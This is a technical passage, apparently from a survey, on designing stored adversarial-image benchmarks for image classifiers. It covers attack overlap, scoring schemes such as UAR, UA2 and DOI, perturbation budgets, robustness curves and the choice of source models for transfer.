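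Patches, which ImageNet-Patch covers, are limited only in area. Attacks with generative models may have no simple limit. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) dismissed one early attack of this kind as weak and another as prone to its generator's instabilities. Newer ones look more useful for a stored dataset. In a *DASH* comparison on CIFAR-100, images from DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model, fooled networks other than the one used to make them 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the source network. For AutoAttack's images, the range was 55% to 64%. The two attacks did not share a budget, so part of the difference may come from DiffAttack making larger changes to the images.

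### Overlap between attacks

Suppose a model labels every picture correctly before any attack, and two attacks each leave 60% of the pictures correct. If both attacks defeat the same 40%, accuracy under the two together is still 60%. If they defeat entirely different pictures, it is 20%. In general, for accuracies a and b in per cent:

max(0, a + b − 100) ≤ accuracy under both ≤ the smaller of a and b

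Pictures that the model got wrong before the attack count as failures under both attacks, which narrows the range. If clean accuracy is 90%, each attack in the example causes new errors on only 30 pictures out of 100, so accuracy under both cannot fall below 30%.

To judge a new attack, a dataset maker can therefore count the pictures that a model classifies correctly under every attack already in the set but misclassifies under the new one. This count depended heavily on the model in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 tests, which used 1,000 pictures, l-infinity noise with a budget of 4/255 and l1 noise with a budget of 2000/255. A network trained against l-infinity noise scored 71.0% under that attack and 16.4% under both, so the l1 attack added 54.6 points of failures. A network trained against l1 noise scored 53.4% under the l-infinity attack and 53.1% under both. The l1 attack added only 0.3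 points there, so someone who had tried only this network would have left it out.

A third network, trained on the more damaging attack for each picture, averaged 64.1% over the two attacks and scored 61.1% when a picture had to survive both. Most pictures therefore either survived both attacks or failed under both. Because the overlap depends on the model's training, it has to be measured on several models trained to resist different attacks, and an attack should be included if it adds many failures on any of them. Rerunning an existing attack from a new random start will usually defeat a few extra pictures too, so a new type should add clearly more than that.

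We can sometimes predict the overlap between attacks from their geometry. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes Croce and Hein's finding that training against l1 and l-infinity noise is enough for robustness to l2 noise as well. The finding is about training, but it suggests that an l2 attack will often add little to a dataset that already has the other two.

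Different attacks can also leave similar patterns. *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples* (2021) grouped attacks that a classifier could not reliably tell apart. Twelve attacks formed six groups, and a set of twenty formed ten. In *PRAT* (2023), the patterns of three separately published attacks, DeepFool, NewtonFool and Carlini–Wagner, overlapped. The model-parsing results in the previous section also suggest this similarity.

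Pattern similarity can identify likely duplicates with little computation, but it doesn't show whether two attacks succeed on the same pictures. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) tracked a network during training against l2 PGD and found that its accuracy could rise against one l2 attack while falling against another. The two attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, use different losses.

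Combining attacks in one image is different from running them separately. *DASH* learns how much weight to give each of several attacks when it builds a single perturbation. On a robust CIFAR-100 model, averaged over tests with and without four cleaning steps, a blend of three attacks succeeded 98.16% of the time and a blend of nine 95.43%. Most of the nine were relatives of FGSM. If the attacks had been run separately, with a success counted whenever any of them fooled the model, adding more could not have lowered the success rate.

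A blended attack can also find failures that separate attacks miss. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker use a fraction of the noise budget and the remaining fraction of a budget for rotating and shifting the picture. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one or the other, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, mixing lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing l1 and l-infinity noise lowered it less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. If a dataset can include only one blended attack, noise with a spatial change is a better candidate than two kinds of noise.

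### ImageNet-UA

ImageNet-UA tests models on attacks absent from their training. Kang and colleagues chose six: l1 noise, elastic, JPEG, and three that draw adversarial fog, snow or striped Gabor noise over the picture. The benchmark uses a score called UAR, which OpenAI announced in August 2019. For each attack, UAR is the sum of a model's accuracies at six strengths, divided by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training reached at those strengths, times 100. The overall score is the average UAR over the six attacks.

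The team trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training with a larger l-infinity budget improved the score on l-infinity attacks up to 16/255, but the score on the six other attacks began to fall at a smaller budget.

| Budget during l-infinity training | UAR on l-infinity attacks | Average UAR on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
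| 8/255 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A tester using only l-infinity images would have preferred the 16/255 model to the 4/255 model, even though the 4/255 model did better against the other attacks. Training on l2 noise gave a higher best average, 50.7. Training on both norms reached 50.9 but took twice the computation.

The paper's 2023 revision, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, provides 18 new attacks and the existing elastic attack. Eight of these form the core benchmark: JPEG, elastic, snow, Gabor, Wood (rings like wood grain), Glitch (shifted colour bands), Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) and Pixel (uneven pixelation). The new score, UA2, is the unweighted average accuracy under these eight attacks at medium strength.

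Kaufmann and colleagues again recommend l2 training as the stronger baseline. A ResNet-50 scored 1.6% with ordinary training, 10.0% with l-infinity training at 8/255 and 13.9% with l2 training. But the whole advantage of l2 training comes from one of the eight attacks.

| ResNet-50 | JPEG | Average of the other seven | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity training | 6.9% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| l2 training | 39.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% |

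Without the JPEG attack, l2 and l-infinity training perform equally well. The original benchmark also included JPEG. On CIFAR-10, the advantage of l2 training disappeared when the models had a large amount of generated training data (51.2% for l2 and 51.5% for l-infinity). There is good evidence that l-infinity scores can be misleading, but the evidence that l2 training is generally better against unfamiliar attacks is weaker than the averages suggest.

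DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, had the highest UA2 in the paper's main comparison, at 27.7%. It also kept 15.3% accuracy under l-infinity PGD at 4/255, but a stronger attack from the AutoAttack group reduced that to zero. The UA2 attacks also use PGD to search, so some of the 27.7% may also be due to a weak search.

If an attack changes pictures in unfamiliar ways, dataset builders need to check that people can still name the object. Kaufmann and colleagues asked raters multiple-choice questions and took the majority answer of four people. This answer was right for 95.4% of clean pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones, but for only 80.2% of those attacked with Glitch. Raters also marked 16% of the Glitch pictures as corrupted or ambiguous. A dataset that includes Glitch should apply it at a lower strength or leave out the unclear pictures.

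ImageNet-UA's attacks are generated during testing, and their usefulness can change once the images are stored. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pictures. The figures below show the accuracy of ViT-small, a vision transformer that scores 78.5% on unaltered images, under attacks computed against ViT-small itself, attacks computed against a ResNet-50, and the same kinds of change with random settings.

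| Attack | Computed against ViT-small | Computed against ResNet-50 | Random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity PGD | 0% | 73.1% | 78.0% |
| JPEG | 0% | 75.0% | 78.0% |
| Elastic | 8.2% | 62.7% | 70.2% |
| Snow | 0.8% | 55.5% | 78.6% |
| Glitch | 0.5% | 46.0% | 65.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | 4.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% |

The JPEG attack did as much damage as any other when its images were computed against ViT-small, but almost none when the images were transferred to other models. Transferred Kaleidoscope images did plenty of damage, but random polygons did just as much, so a stored Kaleidoscope set made this way would mostly measure resistance to clutter. Snow and Glitch kept much more of the extra damage that comes from searching for adversarial settings instead of choosing them at random. Dataset makers should therefore run the random version of each attack as a control, and measure the overlap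 between attacks on transferred images as well as on images computed against the model being tested.

### MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues released MultiRobustBench in February 2023. It compares 16 defences on CIFAR-10 under nine attack types: l1, l2 and l-infinity noise, StAdv, elastic, ReColor, two JPEG attacks with different norms, and LPIPS-bounded changes. It runs each type at 20 strengths, which makes 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. The l-infinity strengths go up to about 25/255, three times the usual limit.

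The attacks differ greatly in difficulty, so Dai and colleagues compare each accuracy with a reference. The competitiveness ratio for one attack is

100 × (accuracy of the defence) / (best achievable accuracy on that attack)

Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, so Dai and colleagues estimate it by training ResNet-18 networks against the exact attack being tested and averaging three runs. A larger network could beat this estimate and score above 100. The benchmark reports the average and the lowest ratio of a defence's accuracy to this estimate, and includes unattacked pictures as one more condition.

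Suppose a defence scores 80% and 5% under two attacks, and the references score 90% and 50%. The ratios are 88.9% and 10%, so the average is 49.4% and the worst case is 10%. If these were two strengths of one attack, UAR would add the scores before dividing, which gives 85/140, or 60.7%. UAR is higher here because the easier attack contributes most of the total.

A network trained on all three kinds of noise with extra data had the best average ratio, 67.76. A network trained only on l2 noise, with a million synthetic pictures, was second at 65.44. A network trained on LPIPS-bounded changes, with a term that keeps its outputs similar across perturbations of the same picture, had the best worst-case ratio, 3.30.

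Since the reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, a ratio of 3.30 means that even this defence classified at most 3.3% of pictures correctly under one of the attacks, while random guessing on CIFAR-10 gets 10%. The true figure is probably lower. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, a position paper by Dai, Xiang and colleagues, repeats the number as "3.30%" robustness, but if the reference scored 50% on that attack, the defence's accuracy was 1.65%.

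A dataset limited to noise would leave out the two pixel-shift attacks, elastic and StAdv, which were generally the hardest. The best average ratio any defence reached was 38.48 on elastic attacks and 50.35 on StAdv, and none of the top three defences overall achieved either. Extra training data raised the average ratio but did not help with StAdv, ReColor or elastic attacks. For networks trained on LPIPS-bounded changes, longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because elastic accuracy fell. Adding elastic attacks to the training made little difference to this.

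The benchmark's other measure, the stability constant, is meant to detect sudden drops between attacks of similar difficulty. The difficulty s of an attack is the error rate of the reference network trained against it. For every pair of an attack P₁ that the defence used in training and another attack P₂ with a difficulty within three percentage points, the benchmark computes

|accuracy under P₁ − accuracy under P₂| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

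and reports the largest value. If two attacks differ in difficulty by 2 points and the defence's accuracy differs by 50, the value is 25. Lower is better.

The published constants are much larger. The defence with the best average ratio, for example, has a constant of 1,901. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so a value of 1,901 requires two attacks whose measured difficulties differ by about 0.05 points or less. A tiny error in the reference accuracy could greatly change such a value. The constant also depends on which attacks the defence trained on. One defence with no adversarial training had a constant of 1.75, because unattacked pictures were its only starting point. Dai and colleagues therefore compare constants only between defences with the same training attacks, and even then, small differences probably mean little.

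All these figures date from 2023. Dai and colleagues also report an average ratio of 69.14 for one of their own networks, but they used weaker noise attacks in that test, so it does not count as beating 67.76. In November 2025, *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* still reported that models trained from scratch often struggle to resist a full range of attacks. The benchmark provides little information about purifiers, because its rules exclude defences with random steps, unusable gradients or an optimisation loop.

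### Averages, worst cases and unforeseen attacks

Tramèr and Boneh, like Ibrahim and colleagues, argue that security requires evaluating the worst case, since an attacker will use whatever works. An average can hide a complete failure. For example, ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network without adversarial training, has a UA2 of 19.2% but an accuracy of zero under the JPEG attack.

"Worst case" has two meanings, however. MultiRobustBench takes the attack with the lowest ratio. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker choose the best attack for each picture, which is stricter, and only this second measure depends on overlap. In the example of two attacks that each leave 60% correct, the first measure is always 60%, while the second can be as low as 20%.

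Averages are useful partly for practical reasons. When the best defence scores only 3.30 in the worst case, a worst-case ranking can barely separate the others, and it may depend on one extreme setting. An average can show progress on eight attacks even if the ninth remains unsolved. It also suits a developer who expects a mixture of attacks, and Kaufmann and colleagues define their score in terms of such a mixture. The choice between the two measures can change the ranking, as in MultiRobustBench, where the top three defences by worst case were fourth, fifth and sixth by average. Those three also had the lowest clean accuracies of the 16 tested.

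For security claims, the main number reported should be the picture-by-picture worst case, provided every attack stays within the stated threat model. An average depends too much on which attacks the maker included, as JPEG's effect on UA2 shows. If a dataset does report an average, it should average within each family first, since one family can have several entries. Three of MultiRobustBench's nine attack types, for example, are norm-bounded noise. With a stored dataset, a tester who saves the result for every picture can easily compute both the worst case and the average later.

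Neither kind of score covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Dai, Xiang and colleagues think one model is unlikely to withstand all present and future types of attack, and they want defences that developers can update quickly when a new one appears. Kang and colleagues concede that their suite cannot guarantee robustness to all conceivable attacks. They argue that it can still help estimate generalisation, because a defence's score on attacks it was not developed against is some evidence of how it will perform on other unfamiliar ones. Researchers use the same reasoning when they test models on new kinds of ordinary data.

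This reply is reasonable, but future attacks are not a random sample from the same source as the test attacks, so the estimate applies only to the kinds of attack in the suite. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues raised accuracy under a group of attacks on CIFAR-10 from 16.9% to 23.5% by penalising uneven losses across the training attacks. The attacks they held out from every model were AutoAttack and stronger settings of familiar noise attacks, so the gain is weak evidence of robustness to colour changes or pixel shifts. Holding out a whole family of attacks would be a better test.

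Developers must also not use the held-out attacks when tuning their defences. Kaufmann and colleagues set aside their 11 non-core attacks for tuning. This rule is harder to enforce with a public dataset, because anyone can train a purifier on the released files. The dataset's maker can keep one family of attacks private and test submitted defences against it, or replace that family in each new release.

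## Choosing perturbation sizes and attack effort

Papers use the word "budget" for two limits. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attack may change the image, and the compute budget limits how long the attack may search, usually counted in steps or passes through the network. A dataset maker has to choose both, because a large ε is of little use if the attack stops searching too early.

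### Attack effort

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, kept ε fixed and varied only the search. They attached a simple classifier to each of 42 pretrained image networks and ran PGD with 10 steps and then with 200. Of the images that the vision transformer ViT-B/16 had classified correctly before the attack, it still classified 60.1% correctly after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16, another transformer, lost only 2.0 points between the two attacks, while 17 of the 42 networks lost at least 20. The longer search raised the total computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

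The short attack's score did not indicate which networks would collapse (the rank correlation was −0.006), but other measurements from the same attack did. One was drift, which Huang and colleagues calculate from the margin, the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. Drift is the extra cut in the margin from taking ten small steps instead of the best single step, divided by the cut that the gradient predicts for the single step. If the predicted cut is 4, the single step actually cuts the margin by 2, and the ten steps cut it by 5, drift is (5 − 2)/4 = 0.75. High drift means that the search was still finding better directions after the first step, so a longer search may find more. A network's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later loss. A tester with time to run the long attack on only 11 networks would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones by choosing those with the highest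 drift, but only 5 by using the short attack's score.

Live benchmarks have to limit this computation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, aim for the most accurate estimate possible "within a reasonable computational budget". The maker of a stored dataset runs each attack only once, so can search for longer. Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of steps or queries, and a dataset maker can use the same plot to decide when to stop. If doubling the steps still noticeably lowers the source model's accuracy, the attack is too short.

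### Robustness curves

A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed it as a replacement for scores at a single budget. Let d be the smallest change that makes a model misread a picture, with d = 0 if the model already misreads it. Then

robust accuracy at ε = share of pictures with d > ε

Here are the values of d for two models on the same ten pictures, in brightness levels out of 255.

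| Model | Smallest change that works | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 9, 12 | 90% | 20% |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 9, 10, 11, 13, 15 | 50% | 50% |

Models A and B both have 90% clean accuracy. A tester who used only a perturbation size of 4/255 would choose A, while one who used only 8/255 would choose B. Their accuracy curves cross at 6/255, where A's accuracy falls from 70% to 40%.

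This also happens with real models. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) tested small CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
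| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at a perturbation size of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Between 4/255 and 8/255 it falls below the method that had been last, but by only one point. The reversal between adversarial training and the robust-loss network is much larger.

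Defences can change rank as the perturbation budget grows, but some of these changes have little practical importance. Dong and colleagues found that the defence TRADES was more robust than ordinary adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 but less robust at 0.15. The larger budget is about 38 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, far more than CIFAR-10 tests normally allow.

A curve can also show that a defence is fitted to one budget. Risse and colleagues found that two networks' curves changed slope at about the ε used in training, which suggests that training had made many pictures just robust enough to withstand perturbations of that size. A test at that ε would overstate the networks' robustness. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they surveyed from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported only one budget.

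### Budgets in different norms

Each curve describes one norm, and a budget in one norm has no fixed equivalent in another. If an attack changes all n colour values by the full l-infinity budget ε, the l2 length of the change is ε√n, which grows with the size of the image.

| Picture | Colour values | Full l-infinity change | Its l2 length | Usual l2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
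| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3.0 |

The l-infinity perturbation on the larger image changes each value by half as much, but its l2 length is three and a half times as great. The usual l2 budgets are much smaller than either length, so the standard l2 and l-infinity tests allow different amounts of change.

For any change δ,

l-infinity size of δ ≤ l2 length of δ ≤ √n × l-infinity size of δ

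A CIFAR-10 model that withstands every l2 change up to 1.74 therefore withstands every l-infinity change up to 8/255. But a model that withstands every l-infinity change up to 8/255 is only guaranteed to withstand l2 changes up to 0.031, because an l2 attacker can put the whole change into one colour value.

Dividing the l2 length by √n gives the root-mean-square error used for DAmageNet, which allows comparisons between images of different sizes. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) use this measure in *ROBIC* and insist on computing it in pixel levels. Some models rescale brightness to between −1 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. A change of 8/255 on the −1 to 1 scale is only four pixel levels, so a tester who overlooks the rescaling could halve the perturbation size.

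### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

A fixed-budget attack, such as PGD, works within a given ε, so each run gives one point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes any error. One common approach keeps a separate ε for each image, lowering it when the current perturbed image fools the model and raising it when it doesn't.

Fixed-budget attacks can also find the smallest perturbation that works if the tester repeats them at different budgets. If an attack works at a budget of 16 levels, the tester can find the smallest whole number of levels at which it works in four more runs, by halving the range each time.

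A dataset maker who has stored the smallest successful change for each picture can work out the source model's whole curve by counting, as in the ten-picture example. As with any attack, the result is an upper estimate.

The same files don't necessarily give the correct curve for any other model. Suppose the smallest change that fools the source model on a photograph of a dog is three levels. A second model that can't be fooled by any change below six levels labels the stored picture correctly. A third model may also label it correctly, even though a different change of only two levels would fool it. If it does, the stored picture doesn't show that the second model is more robust than the third. And when a tester reads off the result at 8/255, the picture has still been changed by only three levels, less than half of what the threat model allows.

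Minimum-norm images also tend to transfer poorly, because they stop just past the source model's decision boundary. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues therefore chose attacks that push the source model towards a confident error. *TREND* (2020) found that images from DeepFool and the basic Carlini–Wagner attack transferred less readily than PGD images. Setting a higher confidence level for the Carlini–Wagner attack improved transfer but made the perturbations larger. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) describes the same trade-off.

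A dataset should therefore store full-strength images at several budgets, and can add the smallest-change images to document the source model. Scoring should be cumulative, so a target model that misclassifies the 4/255 version of an image but not the 8/255 version still fails at 8/255, because the smaller change is also within the larger budget.

### AttackBench's optimality measure

The smallest change that an attack finds may be far from the smallest that exists. Nobody can usually compute the true minimum, so Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compare each attack with the best result from a large pool. For every picture, they keep the smallest successful change that any attack in the pool found, and these changes define a best-known curve. An attack's optimality on one model is

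(aε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (aε₀ − area under the best-known curve)

where a is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best-known change on every picture and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀.

Suppose a model classifies four pictures correctly, and the best-known changes are 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels, so ε₀ = 8. The area under a robustness curve up to ε₀ is the average change, with any change larger than ε₀ counted as ε₀. For the best-known changes, the area is (2 + 4 + 6 + 8)/4 = 5. For an attack that needs 2, 5, 6 and 10 levels, it is (2 + 5 + 6 + 8)/4 = 5.25, so the attack's optimality is (8 − 5.25)/(8 − 5), or about 92%.

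Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models. They allowed at most 2,000 passes per picture, counting both forward passes, which compute the scores, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the best attack for each norm averaged 98.4% for l0, 93.2% for l1, 92.9% for l2 and 97.6% for l-infinity. The best l-infinity attack combined a version of APGD, a fixed-budget attack, with a search over budgets.

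Different implementations of the same attack gave very different results. For l1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART restarted the attack five times by default, which used up the allowed passes before the search reached smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original code scored only 39.1% for l-infinity, while another library's version, which used a different loss, scored 97%. A dataset's documentation should therefore give the library, version, loss and number of restarts, as well as the attack's name and number of steps.

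### Attack frontiers and attack selection

AttackBench scores attacks one at a time, but several attacks together can find smaller changes than any one alone. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) work out how to divide a limited number of passes, or queries, among several attacks. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, with extra runs from random starting points and towards particular wrong classes. Each run may use up to 1,000 queries. They call the best curve known from the whole pool the attack frontier.

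Trying every division of the queries would take too long, so they use a greedy method:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. Consider every permitted way of adding an attack or giving more queries to one already chosen.
3. Divide each option's gain in average optimality by the queries it adds, and take the option with the highest result.
4. Repeat until the queries run out or nothing helps.

For example, an option that adds 40 points for 200 queries gains 0.2 points per query, while one that adds 90 points for 1,000 queries gains 0.09. The method therefore takes the 200-query option first, though this does not guarantee the best possible combination.

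Scionis and colleagues saved the attack selections at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture. Each extends the one before, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue if the result is unclear. They chose the attacks using 17 defended models and tested the selections on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures per model. Average optimality on the new models was within 0.4 points of the average on the original 17.

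They then compared the selections with AutoAttack. The table shows the 12,000-query results on the 13 held-out defences.

| Norm | Matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | Matched or beat it at the usual budget | Average robust accuracy at the usual budget, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
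| l-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. With only 4,000 queries, the selection matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on 12 defences for l2 and 8 for l1.

These results favour the new method for measuring curves, especially in l2. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results, which introduces some error where the real curve bends. In the most common test, l-infinity at a single standard budget, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average and used at most 6,691 queries per image on the held-out models, so a dataset maker who wants only 8/255 images has little reason to switch.

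The team also used AutoAttack to rank the defences at ten budgets. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places across these budgets. Under l-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. Some movement is inevitable, because the ranking almost matches clean accuracy at very small budgets, and every model's accuracy is close to zero at very large ones. Still, the order changes a good deal with the budget, and a leaderboard at one budget doesn't show this.

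### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues define a second frontier to rank defences without choosing an ε. For each picture, they find the smallest successful change against each defence, and the defence frontier takes the largest of these, as if an ideal model combined the best of each defence. A defence's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier.

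Suppose the smallest changes on three pictures are 4, 6 and 2 levels for one defence and 3, 9 and 6 for another. The frontier is 4, 9 and 6, with an average of 6.33. The defences average 4 and 6, so their DOIs are 63% and 95%.

As the example shows, the DOI ranks defences by their average smallest change, since the frontier's area is the same for all of them. The index therefore gives equal weight to all budgets up to the point where the last picture on the frontier fails, which avoids having to choose one. A defence can improve its DOI by making a few pictures extremely hard to attack, even if it does worse at 8/255. In the CIFAR-10 results for l-infinity, a network by Gowal and colleagues has the highest DOI, 87.7%, ahead of two others at about 84%. At 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 66.5%, compared with 67.8% for each of the others. Which network is better depends on the changes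 a user expects to face, and the curves show this more clearly than either number.

The choice of norm matters even more. The same network ranks 14th of 20 under l1 and 16th under l2. Attack effort has much less effect on the ranking within a norm. For six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order is exactly the same at all three query limits.

ROBIC's half-distortion, an older summary of the curve, is the root-mean-square change that halves a model's clean accuracy. For white-box attacks on ImageNet, Maho and colleagues measured 0.10 levels for one ordinary ResNet50 and 2.56 for an adversarially trained one. Half-distortion is easier to interpret than the DOI and doesn't depend on which other defences are compared. But it assumes that accuracy decays exponentially as the change grows, so it would miss a sudden drop just beyond the budget used in training.

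A more serious limitation for purifiers is that all the new framework's attacks need usable gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that the framework therefore does not faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients or contain non-differentiable steps. Many purifiers do one or the other, so their DOIs may be too high.

### Detectable and invalid images

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) object in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 is "unrealistically strong", because a simple detector caught nearly all of its images. On CIFAR-10, the same detector did little better than guessing on images from two minimum-norm attacks. However, the attacked network had no defence, so the attack needed far less than 8/255, and the attack was not adapted to the detector. The result is still a good reason to include smaller perturbations.

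More seriously, a large change can alter what the picture shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best model at 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each image. The researchers accepted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They judged 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class, and the rest showed no clear object.

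Removing the affected pictures raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The team estimated that people would score only about 90% on the full set of attacked images, so 100% is not a reasonable target for a model. The study is small, its raters were not independent, and its source model was unusually robust. An attack on such a model often has to add features that resemble another class, whereas an undefended network may fail on changes that look like faint noise. The share of invalid images at 8/255 therefore depends on the source model as well as on ε.

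A budget of 8/255 can still be useful on CIFAR-10, but people should check the images in any dataset that includes it, particularly images computed against robust models. Larger budgets are also useful for checking that the attack works. AttackBench records each attack's success rate with no limit on the size of the change, and a rate much below 100% suggests a fault in the attack.

### Choosing a grid of budgets

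A grid should include budgets at which the systems under test get different scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which makes them almost impossible to rank. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using an l-infinity budget of 0.375/255. A dataset stored as ordinary image files can't use a budget that small, because those files hold whole brightness levels and the smallest possible change is 1/255.

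For l-infinity attacks, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 are sensible defaults, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used these four. The lower values show differences among weak models, and the higher values show differences among strong ones. Most systems will be tested on stored images that were made against a different model, which weakens the attack. It can therefore be worth adding 16/255 for images made against undefended models, although *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that transfer tests have moved down to 8/255 and 4/255.

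For other norms and image sizes, a pilot test is safer than converting these numbers. Scionis and colleagues chose nine of their ten budgets for each model from percentiles of the smallest changes that fooled it. A shared dataset needs one grid for all models. Its maker can run a minimum-norm attack on several models, from undefended to very robust, pool the results and take, say, the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles. The grid should also include the norm's usual budget, for comparison with published results. It should include a budget slightly above those that defences commonly train on as well, to catch the sudden drops that Risse and colleagues' slope changes suggest.

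With 1,000 photographs, six attacks and five source models, each perturbation budget adds 30,000 images, so four budgets require 120,000. If that is too many, it is better to drop a budget than to shorten the attacks, because a tester can estimate accuracy at the missing budget from the neighbouring ones but can't tell how much weaker attacks have inflated accuracy at every budget.

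## Choosing the models the images are made against

A stored adversarial image tests a new model only if the attack transfers to that model. Transfer depends on how closely the new model's gradient matches that of the source model, which the image was made against. Suppose the source model's gradient on a three-pixel picture has the signs +, −, +, so a PGD step of size α raises the first and third pixels and lowers the second. If the new model's gradient at those pixels is 0.5, −0.2 and −0.4, the step raises its loss by about α(0.5 + 0.2 − 0.4) = 0.3α. A step of the same size computed from the new model's own gradient would raise its loss by about 1.1α.

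### Architecture, pretraining and training data

Similar models tend to have similar gradients, but two models usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which similarity matters. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated the effects of these differences by training 60 detectors of manipulated face images. The detectors cover every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training data. They attacked 2,000 images on each detector with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and tested the attacked images on all the other detectors, which gave 3,540 source–target pairs per attack.

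The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when source and target shared one property, with the others held fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The second attack averages its gradients over slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image. This may make it rely less on quirks of one architecture and more on weaknesses that come from the training data, though Mamede and colleagues didn't measure gradients to check. Their detectors have only two output classes, and the team trained each one only once, so these effects may differ in size for ImageNet classifiers. Still, models with different architectures can be closely related if they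 share pretraining, so a dataset should record each model's pretraining.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) compared five source models, from ResNet-18 to ViT-B/16, on eleven targets and found that deeper or more complex sources did not always give better transfer.

### Attacks designed to transfer

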